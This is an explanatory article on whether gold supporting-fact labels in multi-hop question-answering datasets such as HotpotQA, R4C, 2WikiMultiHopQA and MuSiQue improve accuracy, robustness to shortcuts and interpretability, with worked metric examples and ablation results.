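# Do gold supporting-fact labels make open-domain question answering more interpretable, less biased and more accurate?

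## What supporting-fact labels are and what they were expected to do

In open-domain question answering, a system receives a question in ordinary language, without an accompanying passage, and has to find a short answer in a large collection of documents, often all of English Wikipedia. Most datasets for this task contain questions and correct answers. In some, human annotators have also marked the sentences a person needs to reach the answer. Researchers call these sentences supporting facts, and they call the labels "gold" because they treat them as correct when training and grading systems.

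The people who commissioned supporting-fact labels hoped they would make answers more accurate. They and later researchers also hoped that training on the labels would make a system rely less on accidental patterns in the data and enable it to show users the evidence behind an answer. A system can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others, so each needs its own test.

### Finding documents and reading them

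*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, a system whose two-part design many later systems kept. A retriever compares the words and word pairs in the question with those in about five million Wikipedia articles and returns the five best matches. A neural network called the reader then scores stretches of text in those articles and outputs the likeliest one as the answer. Large language models now usually do the reading, and many systems alternate between reasoning and further searches instead of searching once, according to a survey by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*. These systems still have to find the right text and read it correctly, and they can fail at either.

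A multi-hop question is written to require facts from two or more passages. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to identify him as Thom Yorke and then look up Yorke's date of birth. Yorke is the "bridge entity" that connects the two passages.

The training data that are easiest to collect for a reader consist only of questions and answers. Chen and colleagues had three datasets of this kind and added the missing passages automatically, by running the retriever on each question and looking for retrieved paragraphs that contained the answer. This method, called distant supervision, takes little work, but a paragraph can contain the answer without supporting it. For example, if the question is who wrote the film *Gigli*, the paragraph may name Martin Brest only as its director. The problem is worse for multi-hop questions, because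 the paragraph containing the answer is only half of the evidence. In strong supervision, the training data also identify the text from which the answer follows.

### Building HotpotQA

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) introduced sentence-level supporting facts in *HotpotQA*, a dataset that is still a standard benchmark. They began with the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article. A link usually reflects some relation between the two articles' subjects, so a linked pair of paragraphs is a promising basis for a multi-hop question. But articles often link to countries they have little in common with, and crowd workers struggle to write sensible questions about technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol. The team therefore used only links to pages in categories they had picked by hand.

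About three quarters of the pairs came from this graph of links. The rest came from 42 lists of similar things and were used for comparison questions, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC are from the same country. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a pair of paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, gave the answer and marked the sentences that determine it.

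One of the resulting questions asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun. The two gold paragraphs contain eight sentences, and the worker marked five of them.

| No. | Paragraph | Content of the sentence | Supporting fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return to Olympus | The album is the only one by the rock band Malfunkshun | yes |
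| 2 | Return to Olympus | It appeared after the band's break-up and after the death of its singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone | yes |
| 3 | Return to Olympus | Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs and put the album out | no |
| 4 | Mother Love Bone | The group was a rock band from Seattle, formed in 1987 | yes |
| 5 | Mother Love Bone | It was active until 1990 | no |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | Frontman Andrew Wood contributed to its rise | yes |
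| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of "Apple" | yes |
| 8 | Mother Love Bone | The album came out some months later | no |

Sentences 6 and 7 identify Wood, and sentences 2 and 1 connect Wood to Malfunkshun. Sentence 4 adds little, and another annotator might have left it out. A marked sentence can also contain details that don't matter to the answer, which is why *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) labels individual relations instead.

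HotpotQA has 112,779 examples, which its makers sorted by difficulty. They first set aside 18,089 questions written by workers whose sampled questions mostly needed only one paragraph. They then ran a question-answering model on the rest, and it answered 60% of them (56,814) correctly and with high confidence. The training set of 90,564 questions combines these two groups with 15,661 of the remaining, harder questions. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, contain only hard questions. Scores on HotpotQA therefore measure performance on questions that were difficult for a good 2018 model, which is not quite the same as questions that require two hops.

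HotpotQA has a separate test set for each of its two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in random order: the two gold ones and eight others that a word-matching search returned for the question. In the full-wiki setting, it must instead search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. Only the full-wiki setting is open-domain question answering in the strict sense, but much of the research on supporting facts uses the distractor setting because it takes less computation and makes the reader's performance easier to isolate. *Bactrainus* (2025), itself a distractor study, warns that results from the two settings are not interchangeable. The first HotpotQA model scored more than 24 points lower on answer F1 (defined below) in the full-wiki test than in the distractor test.

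Researchers still run HotpotQA questions against the full collection, where the labels also help diagnose errors. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports results for 1,000 questions with a search over 5.23 million paragraphs. When the search had missed gold paragraphs, supplying them and repeating the final step raised the share of exactly correct answers from 1.36% to 26.84%. Separating search failures from reading failures in this way requires a record of which paragraphs each question needs.

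### Scoring answers and evidence

HotpotQA took its two answer scores from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset of questions about single paragraphs. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) gives a prediction $\hat{a}$ one point if it is identical to the gold answer $a$ and nothing otherwise, and averages over the $N$ questions:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

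F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It combines precision $P$, the share of the predicted words that occur in the gold answer, with recall $R$, the share of the gold words that occur in the prediction:

$$P = \frac{|\hat{a} \cap a|}{|\hat{a}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|\hat{a} \cap a|}{|a|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The same formulas work for supporting facts if one counts sentences instead of words. To obtain joint F1, Yang and colleagues multiply the two precisions and the two recalls for each question before combining them:

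$$P_J = P_{\text{ans}} \times P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R_J = R_{\text{ans}} \times R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad F_{1,J} = \frac{2 P_J R_J}{P_J + R_J}$$

Here $J$ stands for "joint". A question's joint EM is 1 if the answer and the set of supporting sentences are both exactly right, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a system answers the Mother Love Bone question with "band Malfunkshun" and offers sentences 1, 2 and 3 as evidence. The gold answer is "Malfunkshun", so one of the system's two words is correct. Two of its three sentences are among the five gold sentences.

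| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1/2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Supporting facts | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.500 |
| Joint | 1/3 | 2/5 | 0.364 |

The system would have scored a perfect 1 on the answer if it had given just the word "Malfunkshun", but its joint F1 would still have been 0.5. All of its evidence comes from the first paragraph, which never mentions "Apple". Joint F1 also falls below answer F1 in averages over whole test sets. On *XHotpotQA* (2026), a cross-lingual benchmark of multi-hop questions, the best pipeline reached an answer F1 of 51.62 and a joint F1 of 40.49.

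A low evidence score may reflect the labels rather than the system. *HotpotQA* estimated human performance by having at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 sampled questions and mark the supporting facts, then grading the original worker against whichever new worker agreed best. The original workers scored 83.60 EM and 91.40 F1 on answers, and 61.50 EM and 90.04 F1 on supporting facts. For nearly four questions in ten, the original worker's selection of sentences differed from that of every new worker. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing supporting facts may be more subjective than answering. *XHotpotQA* adds that a system may find a different chain of sentences that is also correct and lose points for it.

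### What people expected, and what would show it

Supporting-fact labels could make answers more accurate by showing a model during training which sentences contain the evidence. A model trained only on answers learns that "Malfunkshun" is correct, but not which sentences in the ten paragraphs support it. Yang and colleagues used the labels to train their model to predict the probability that each sentence is a supporting fact, as well as the answer, and penalised mistakes on both. Since the two tasks share most of the network, learning to pick evidence might improve the answers.

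To test whether supporting-fact labels improve accuracy, one can train the same model on the same questions with and without the labels, then compare answer EM and F1 on new questions. A gain larger than the variation between training runs would be evidence that the labels help. The claim would be weakened if there were no gain, or if spending the same money on more questions and answers would have produced the same gain. Removing the labels lowered the original HotpotQA model's F1 by about two points, but that was in the distractor setting, where the model is given the paragraphs to read. To support the claim for open-domain question answering, the gain would also have to appear when the system does its own searching.

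The second hope was that the labels would make question answering less biased. Bias here means dataset bias, which refers to regularities in a collection of questions that happen to point to the right answer, not prejudice against groups of people. Researchers call such a regularity a reasoning shortcut when a model can use it to answer correctly without the intended reasoning. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) treat the two terms as nearly equivalent in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*.

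Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. A HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. A model is meant to learn from the paragraph about the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph about the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

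The way HotpotQA was built made such accidents likely. Jiang and Bansal (2019) point out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that the workers wrote their questions without seeing the eight distractors, so nothing guarantees that both gold paragraphs are necessary when all ten paragraphs are present. They also explain why supporting facts ought to help. A model that simply picks the only animal does not need the sentence about the reserve. If that sentence is a gold supporting fact, training penalises the model for leaving it out and so pushes it towards the first hop. The weakness in this argument is that the penalty applies to the choice of sentences, so the model could learn to choose them well and still answer by the shortcut.

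We can't tell from ordinary accuracy whether the labels reduce a model's dependence on a shortcut, because shortcuts raise ordinary accuracy too. The test requires questions on which the shortcut fails but the correct answer stays the same, such as the bonobo question with an added paragraph about another animal that once had a different name. If the model with labels loses fewer points on such questions than the same model without them, the labels have reduced its dependence on the shortcut. Equal losses are evidence that they have not. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes a complementary method that examines the dataset itself, by training a model on deliberately incomplete input, such as one paragraph at a time, and counting how many supposedly multi-hop questions it still answers.

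The last expected benefit is interpretability. A system that shows sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 beside the answer "Malfunkshun" lets its user check the answer against those sentences. Yang and colleagues proposed to measure interpretability by comparing the predicted supporting facts with the gold ones. A high score shows that the system selects the sentences a person would select, but not that it used them to reach the answer. Their model outputs the answer and the sentences separately, and either can be right when the other is wrong.

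Large language models make the problem more acute because they can answer from memory. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 29.4 EM and 39.7 F1 on 1,000 HotpotQA questions without any documents. In the same test on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset whose makers tried to remove shortcuts, GPT-4o-mini scored 13.1 EM and the newer GPT-5 scored 25.0. Stronger models will presumably remember more. When a model answers from memory, the sentences shown below the answer may be true and relevant but have played no part in producing it.

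A better test is to replace "Malfunkshun" with another band's name throughout the paragraphs and ask the question again. If the system now returns the new name, its answer depends on the text, but if it still returns "Malfunkshun", the displayed sentences were not the reason for its answer. Testing whether the evidence helps people requires experiments with people. If it does help, those who see the supporting facts should accept more of the correct answers and reject more of the wrong ones than those who see only the answer.

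## How finely the evidence is labelled, from sentences to single relations

A supporting fact in HotpotQA is a whole sentence, which can contain several facts. The first sentence of the Mother Love Bone example states that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Inoue and colleagues argue that only the second fact belongs to the reasoning, because the question asks for a band. A system gets full credit for choosing the sentence whichever fact it used, so choosing the right sentences does not prove that it reasoned correctly.

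The example is less clear-cut than Inoue and colleagues suggest, because sentence 2 mentions "the band" without naming it, and a reader needs to know who made the album to work out that Andrew Wood sang for Malfunkshun. But their objection holds in general, and it led them to label the relations a reader has to establish instead of the sentences that contain those relations.

### Derivations in R4C

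Their dataset, R4C (short for "Right for the Right Reasons"), adds derivations to questions from HotpotQA. A derivation is a set of steps $d_i = \langle d_i^h, d_i^r, d_i^t \rangle$. The head $d_i^h$ and the tail $d_i^t$ are noun phrases, and $d_i^r$ is a verb phrase that relates them. A derivation for the Mother Love Bone question could look like this:

| Head | Relation | Tail | Source sentences |
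|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | is | a rock band | 1 |
| Andrew Wood | is lead singer of | Malfunkshun | 1, 2 |
| Andrew Wood | is a member of | Mother Love Bone | 2, 6 |
| Andrew Wood | died just before the release of | "Apple" | 7 |

The relations here use nothing from sentence 4, which the HotpotQA worker marked, and do not include the album. Annotators may use words that do not appear in the articles, such as "is lead singer of". A fixed list of relations would have made scoring easier but limited what annotators could express.

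Crowd workers first answered the question from its two supporting articles, choosing among the correct answer, three wrong ones and "neither". They then clicked on a sentence and typed in a head, a relation and a tail. The interface suggested phrases from the articles and highlighted HotpotQA's supporting facts, but workers could also use other sentences. The instructions required even obvious steps to be written down. For example, a derivation for a question about the birthday of Barack Obama's wife had to include the step that his wife is Michelle Obama.

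Only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate could take the qualification test, which paid 15 cents per question. Of 256 workers, 45 passed. For each question, three of these workers wrote derivations and received 30 cents each, so labelling one question cost 90 cents before fees and checks.

Inoue and colleagues sampled 6,000 questions. They discarded submissions with a wrong answer or "neither", kept only questions with exactly three derivations left, and then removed development questions that failed a further check. These steps removed almost a quarter of the questions, probably the more confusing ones. The final dataset has 4,588 questions and 13,764 derivations, and about two thirds of the derivations have two steps.

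In that further check, three workers saw each development question with a derivation but without the articles, and judged whether they could answer it. The majority said yes for 95.2% of the derivations. Agreement between the workers was only 0.263 on Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

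An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low alpha of 0.263 is partly due to the high approval rate. If 95% of all votes are "yes", two randomly chosen votes agree about 90% of the time, and an alpha of 0.263 corresponds to actual agreement of about 93%. The check is therefore reasonable evidence that most derivations are good, but it is a poor way to identify the bad ones.

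Two outside experts also examined 50 individual steps, and both judged that 48 followed from their source sentences. Some wording is still loose. In one published sample, an article describes the film director Adriana Trigiani as "based in" Greenwich Village, but the derivation describes her as "from" there.

### Scoring a derivation

Different people will word the same relation differently, so R4C's score gives partial credit. It compares each step $d$ in the system's derivation $D$ with each step $g$ in a gold derivation $G$, and averages the similarity $s$ of the heads, the relations and the tails:

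$$a(d,g) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[s(d^h,g^h) + s(d^r,g^r) + s(d^t,g^t)\right]$$

The similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many single-character edits turn one phrase into the other. The scorer then pairs the system's steps with gold steps, using each step at most once, and looks for the pairing $A$ with the highest total:

$$c(D;G) = \max_{A} \sum_{(d,g) \in A} a(d,g)$$

It repeats this for all three gold derivations and keeps the one with the highest total as $G^*$. Precision divides $c(D;G^*)$ by the number of steps in $D$, and recall divides it by the number of steps in $G^*$.

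In the worked example of Inoue and colleagues, a system produces three steps and the gold derivation has five. The best pairing gives matches of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, which add up to 1.9:

$$P = \frac{1.9}{3} = 0.633, \qquad R = \frac{1.9}{5} = 0.380, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.633 \times 0.380}{0.633 + 0.380} = 0.475$$

The weak match of 0.1 lowers precision, and the two gold steps without a partner lower recall.

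The similarity depends on spelling, so it may not reflect meaning. If one divides the number of edits by the length of the longer phrase, "is in" and "is located in" have a similarity of only 0.38, while "is north of" and "is south of" reach 0.82. A step with the right two places but the opposite direction would then score 0.94 overall.

Using three gold derivations reduces the first kind of error. Qualified workers wrote new derivations for 100 development questions, and Inoue and colleagues scored these as if a system had produced them. The average F1 was 69.0 against one gold derivation, 73.2 against two and 75.6 against three. Scores for relations alone rose by 14.5 points and scores for entities by 8.0, so people differ more in how they phrase relations than in how they name entities. A score of 75.6 is a rough ceiling, since a system that worked as well as these annotators would score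 about that much.

Inoue and colleagues tested whether the task differs from selecting sentences by giving the gold supporting facts to two simple programs. One extracted every relation it could find and scored 16.5 F1. It recovered about half of the gold content but added many irrelevant steps, such as the statement that *Return to Olympus* is an album. The other built one step per sentence from the article's title, the main verb and the phrase after the verb, and scored 55.4 F1.

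Inoue and colleagues stress how far these scores fall below the human one. However, the second program doesn't use the question at all, and it still scores 55.4, almost three quarters of the human score, once someone has picked the sentences for it. A middling score on R4C is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

R4C is a test of reasoning, and its makers did not train any system on its derivations. They expected others to train a system on a large set of answers first and then fine-tune it on the smaller set of derivations. They did not measure whether the derivations improve accuracy or reduce dataset bias. *Iteratively Prompt Pre-trained Language Models for Chain of Thought* (2022) is one of the later papers that used the derivations in experiments with models.

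### Triples from a database, and chains of smaller questions

At 90 cents a question, derivations for a dataset the size of HotpotQA would have cost about $100,000. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) considered R4C too small for training and generated their labels automatically. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions and combines Wikipedia articles with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a property and an object.

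One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The program that wrote it started from two triples: the 7th Earl's father was the 6th Earl, and the 6th Earl's father was the 5th Earl. A logical rule combines them:

$$\text{father}(a,b) \land \text{father}(b,c) \Rightarrow \text{paternal grandfather}(a,c)$$

The dataset uses 28 such rules. A template turns the conclusion into a question, and the two original triples become the question's evidence labels. The dataset also records a supporting sentence for each triple. Unlike HotpotQA's sentence labels, the triples identify the 6th Earl as the link and specify how he is related to the other two men.

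2WikiMultiHopQA supports Inoue and colleagues' objection more strongly than R4C does, because Ho and colleagues trained a system to produce both kinds of label. On 100 test questions, the system scored 69.9 F1 on supporting sentences and 16.7 on triples, while three graduate students averaged 92.6 and 75.6. Ho and colleagues suspect that the students lost points on triples because Wikidata can list several names for one person, while the gold triples use only one. That problem would affect the system too, but it can hardly explain the gap of almost 60 points between the system and the students on triples.

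The result was most extreme for questions built with the logical rules. On the whole test set, the system's answers to these questions scored 62.6 F1 and its triples 2.9. These scores don't show whether the system found grandfathers without linking the generations, or linked them but failed to write the links in the required form.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, took a different approach and labelled each question with the smaller questions it consists of. They started from five existing datasets of simple questions, each with an answer and a paragraph that contains it. Two questions can form a chain if the answer to the first is a named entity that occurs in the second. MuSiQue has 24,814 questions with two to four steps, arranged in six patterns. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" breaks down as follows:

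1. At what location did Billy Giles die? Belfast.
2. What part of the UK is Belfast located in? Northern Ireland.
3. What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland? The pound sterling.

The evidence labels already existed, so crowd workers only had to confirm that the links referred to the same thing and write the combined question. Trivedi and colleagues also filtered out pairs if a model could answer the second question with the linking entity removed, which makes the recorded steps more likely to be necessary.

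MuSiQue's labels identify supporting paragraphs but not sentences, as *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) notes, so in this respect they are coarser than HotpotQA's. But they also give the order of the steps and the answer to each, so a researcher can see where a system went wrong. If it answers "euro", it may have placed Giles's death in Dublin, or found Belfast but got the currency wrong.

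Researchers still use these chains to build training data. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) splits MuSiQue questions into their recorded steps and uses placeholders for earlier answers in later steps. In the final test, the model must answer the whole question without seeing the steps.

| Dataset | Questions | Evidence labels | Origin of the labels | Human F1 on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
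| HotpotQA | 112,779 | sentences | workers who wrote the questions | 90.0 |
| R4C | 4,588 | relations in free wording | three workers per question | 75.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | triples and sentences | Wikidata, by program | 75.6 (triples), 92.6 (sentences) |
| MuSiQue | 24,814 | smaller questions, their answers and paragraphs | older datasets | 93.9 (paragraphs) |

The scoring rules differ, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. People reproduce paragraph and sentence labels quite well but do worse on relations, where wording and naming matter.

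Even a list of relations can leave out part of the reasoning. Another R4C question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The derivation records that Derrickson is an American director and that Wood was an American filmmaker, but it omits the comparison that produces the answer "yes". Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues more generally that evidence alone does not explain an answer, because it does not show how it leads to that answer.

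Wang, Tao and colleagues (*R3*, 2020) labelled this missing part for more than 60,000 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. For a question about how many field goals in a football game were longer than 40 yards, their annotation first lists the operations, which are filtering the field goals by length and then counting them. It then gives the distances from the text (48, 29 and 41 yards) and the result of each operation, ending with the answer, 2. The scheme works because these questions need only a small set of operations, which the annotators chose from a fixed list.

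### How reliable the labels are

The human F1 of 90.0 on supporting facts in *HotpotQA* overstates how well workers typically agree, because it counts only the best match among several workers. The benchmark grades a system against the original worker alone. In R4C, human scores fell by more than six points when they were computed against one gold derivation instead of three. A system that chose sentences as a typical worker does would presumably also score below 90 on HotpotQA.

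Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. Tan finds that researchers have asked annotators different questions, which could change the result. Some researchers ask for the sentences "required" to answer, and others ask whether the chosen sentences alone would give a strong reason to believe a claim. An annotator who wants to include everything helpful would keep sentence 4 of the Mother Love Bone example, and one who wants the smallest sufficient set would drop it.

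Agreement is higher for paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues had the same workers label 125 questions from each of three datasets. The majority choice of three workers had an F1 of 92.5 on HotpotQA, 93.9 on MuSiQue and 99.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the team kept only the 7 of 15 workers who had scored above 75 on all three datasets in a trial round.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, and automatic labels can be wrong without any annotator noticing. To find the supporting sentence for a triple, Ho and colleagues took the first sentence in the subject's article that contained the object's name. Wikidata records Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but the first sentence in her article with his name is only about her heading the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues wrote rules to remove such cases, then checked 100 training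 questions by hand and found that eight still had a sentence that did not support its triple.

*A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues, 2020) reports an expert audit of 50 questions from each of six reading datasets, including HotpotQA. The experts judged the expected answer debatable in eight of the 50 HotpotQA questions (16%). In two of the eight, the text contained several plausible answers and the dataset had picked one arbitrarily. Distractor paragraphs, which the workers never saw, can cause this problem if they contain a better answer.

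Schlegel and colleagues also tested how well simple word overlap predicts the supporting sentences. A classifier that used four measures of overlap with the question, plus the sentence's position, scored 26 F1 on the HotpotQA sample. This was better than random guessing but far below the score of HotpotQA's own neural model, about 66 F1. A model can therefore earn some of its supporting-fact score with little understanding.

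Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found more problems in a larger, more recent audit, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave 250 HotpotQA questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 66 questions as badly written and found that six of the others had wrong answers on record. In the reading datasets, most of the removed questions were so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. Flaws in the benchmark caused 91% of the models' apparent errors on the original questions.

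Vendrow and colleagues checked questions and answers but not supporting facts. Their result still matters for the evidence labels, because a question with several good answers probably has several good sets of evidence. They may have missed some faults, since they did not inspect questions for which every model gave the recorded answer.

*REALHOP* (2026) reports a direct check of gold evidence on questions rewritten from MuSiQue with invented names. Two annotators judged whether the evidence in 100 items matched the question and supported the answer. They agreed on 95, and a third annotator settled the rest. In the final judgements, two items had a faulty chain, both because a pronoun referred to the wrong thing. The 2% error rate is low, but these items had already been extensively edited, so it is weak evidence about the original dataset.

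### When more than one set of evidence is valid

An evidence label can be correct but incomplete. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Label Smoothing on Multi-hop Question Answering*, give an example from HotpotQA's training set. The question asks which county the Tysons Galleria shopping mall is in, and the answer is Fairfax County. The gold evidence places the mall in McLean, and McLean in Fairfax County. But a paragraph about Tysons, Virginia, which the dataset treats as a distractor, also contains the answer. One of its sentences places the mall in Tysons, and the next calls Tysons Fairfax County's central business district.

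A system that answered correctly and showed those two sentences would score 1 for its answer and 0 for its supporting facts, so its joint F1 would be 0. During training, it would learn from the labels that the paragraph about Tysons is irrelevant. R4C's three derivations don't solve this problem. All three workers saw only the two gold articles, so their derivations capture different ways of wording the evidence but not a route through a third article.

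Current research often assumes that the labelled evidence is the only valid evidence. *FaithRL* (2026), a method for training language models to reason from documents, defines the evidence for a question as the smallest set of facts needed to answer it, and treats this set as unique in standard multi-hop tasks. A valid step through the Tysons paragraph would fall outside this set. *QueryFlow* (2026) grades a search system against the documents that contain HotpotQA's supporting facts, so a search that returned the article on Tysons instead of the one on McLean would lose points.

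Some datasets do record alternative sets of evidence. *InteGround* (2025) notes that WiCE, a collection of claims with evidence, often lists several valid sets for one claim. When Trivedi and colleagues made unanswerable versions of MuSiQue questions, removing only the labelled paragraph could have left another with the same information. They therefore made sure that the answer to one of the smaller questions making up each question appeared in none of the paragraphs. One of the team then checked 50 answerable and unanswerable questions and agreed with the label on 45.

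Yin and colleagues tried to limit the damage during training with label smoothing, which makes the labels less absolute. If $q$ is the original label, $K$ the number of possible labels and $\epsilon$ a small weight, the new target is

$$q' = (1-\epsilon)\,q + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

With two possible labels and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a gold paragraph has a target of 0.95 instead of 1, and any other paragraph has 0.05 instead of 0. The weight $\epsilon$ shrinks during training until the original labels return. The softer targets make the model less certain that the Tysons paragraph is useless, but they do the same for paragraphs unrelated to the question.

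## What the labels add to answer accuracy, and at what cost

Supporting-fact labels can help a reader in two ways. In joint training, the reader learns to predict the supporting facts as well as the answer. In filtering, a separate program called a selector learns from the labels which text is relevant, and the reader receives only the text the selector keeps.

### Joint training and filtering

A jointly trained reader has two outputs. One estimates how likely the answer is to start or end at each word, and the other is a classifier that judges each sentence. The model in *HotpotQA* takes the numbers its network has computed for the first and last positions of a sentence and turns them into a probability $p_j$ that the sentence is a supporting fact. If $y_j$ is 1 for a gold sentence and 0 for any other, the loss for the evidence is

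$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_j \left[\, y_j \ln p_j + (1-y_j)\ln(1-p_j) \,\right]$$

Sentence 7 of the Mother Love Bone example, about Andrew Wood's death, is a gold sentence. If the model gives it a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.61 to the loss, but at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the network to reduce the combined loss

$$L = L_{\text{start}} + L_{\text{end}} + \lambda L_{\text{sup}}$$

where $L_{\text{start}}$ and $L_{\text{end}}$ penalise mistakes about the first and last word of the answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much mistakes about the evidence count. Many systems add another term for deciding whether the answer is "yes", "no" or a stretch of text.

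Because the two outputs share the network's lower layers, correcting the model on sentence 7 also changes the numbers it uses to compute the answer. After training, the model needs no labels, but it still has to process all ten paragraphs.

Filtering removes some of that text. *Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) trains a selector to compare the ten paragraphs in pairs and rank the gold ones above the others. The selector passes the top two to a jointly trained reader, so the system uses the labels for both filtering and joint training.

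Irrelevant text can greatly reduce answer accuracy. Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Supporting Facts for Multi-hop Question Answering with Document Graph Networks*, fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on HotpotQA questions whose answers are stretches of text. BERT's answer F1 was 75 with only the supporting facts, 60 with five extra sentences, 44 with twenty and 42 with thirty. The supporting facts were present every time, so the extra sentences caused the whole loss. Thayaparan and colleagues did not optimize the fine-tuned model, and a better-tuned one might lose less.

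If the selector filters out a sentence the reader needs, the reader can't recover it. Alkhaldi, Chu and Kurohashi give an example in *Flexibly Focusing on Supporting Facts, Using Bridge Links*. The question asks which Mexican Formula One driver has finished on the podium besides the Force India driver born in 1990. The selector missed the sentence about Pedro Rodríguez, the correct answer, and kept two sentences about Sergio Pérez, the driver the question rules out. A reader given only those two sentences answered "Sergio Pérez", while a reader given the full paragraphs with the same two sentences marked answered correctly.

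Mistakes in choosing paragraphs reduce answer accuracy less on average. The selector of Tu and colleagues found both gold paragraphs for 91.4% of the development questions. Their system reached an answer F1 of 74.81 with the selected paragraphs and 77.16 with the gold ones, so selection errors lowered F1 by 2.35 points. In about half of the failures, the selector still kept the paragraph that contained the answer, which helps explain the small loss.

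Choosing sentences is riskier. *Answering while Summarizing* (2019) reports a loss of about five points when answers could come only from the predicted sentences. One precaution is to filter loosely. The selector in *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) keeps any paragraph that scores above 0.1 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. It retains 97% of the relevant material, but almost a third of what it keeps is irrelevant.

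### HotpotQA's ablation

An ablation removes one component of a system and measures how much worse the system gets. The original HotpotQA paper includes one for the supporting-fact labels, on the development questions of the distractor setting:

| Training and input | Answer EM | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten paragraphs, no supporting-fact labels in training | 42.79 | 56.19 |
| All ten paragraphs, joint training with the labels | 44.44 | 58.28 |
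| Only the two gold paragraphs as input | 48.38 | 63.58 |
| Only the gold sentences as input | 51.95 | 66.98 |

Joint training with the labels raised F1 from 56.19 to 58.28, a gain of 2.09 points. The model scored 66.98 when it was given the gold sentences for the questions it was tested on. A system in use has no such labels and has to find the evidence itself, so the 66.98 is an estimate of how well this reader would do with a perfect selector. It is a ceiling for filtering rather than a gain from training.

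The ceiling is 10.79 points above the score without labels, and joint training gained about a fifth of that. Yang and colleagues concluded that their way of using the labels was "most likely suboptimal". Most of the remaining gain comes from removing whole paragraphs. Starting from the jointly trained model, removing the eight distractor paragraphs adds 5.30 points, and then removing the other sentences in the gold paragraphs adds 3.40.

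Even a very good selector might not reach this ceiling, because the people who marked the sentences knew the answer. In the Mother Love Bone example, the gold selection leaves out sentence 3, which mentions Pearl Jam, another band that a reader could mistake for the answer.

Alkhaldi and colleagues found a related problem in a question about whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam titles. The sentence that introduces Stark, the correct answer, is labelled a supporting fact, but the equivalent sentence about Leconte is not. To reproduce the labels exactly, a selector would have to know the answer before choosing the evidence. They saw this problem in five of 20 sampled questions.

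In Yang and colleagues' ablation, training without the labels lowered F1 by about two points, and also removing the easy questions from the training set lowered it by another 1.07. Labels on all of the roughly 90,000 training questions therefore raised F1 about twice as much as the easy questions did.

But the original model was also far from its best. *Answering while Summarizing* rebuilt it with different settings, mainly internal layers three times as wide, and raised answer F1 from 58.3 to 67.3. These changes added 9 points, over four times as much as the labels did. The ablation also reports only one score for each version and does not cover the full-wiki setting.

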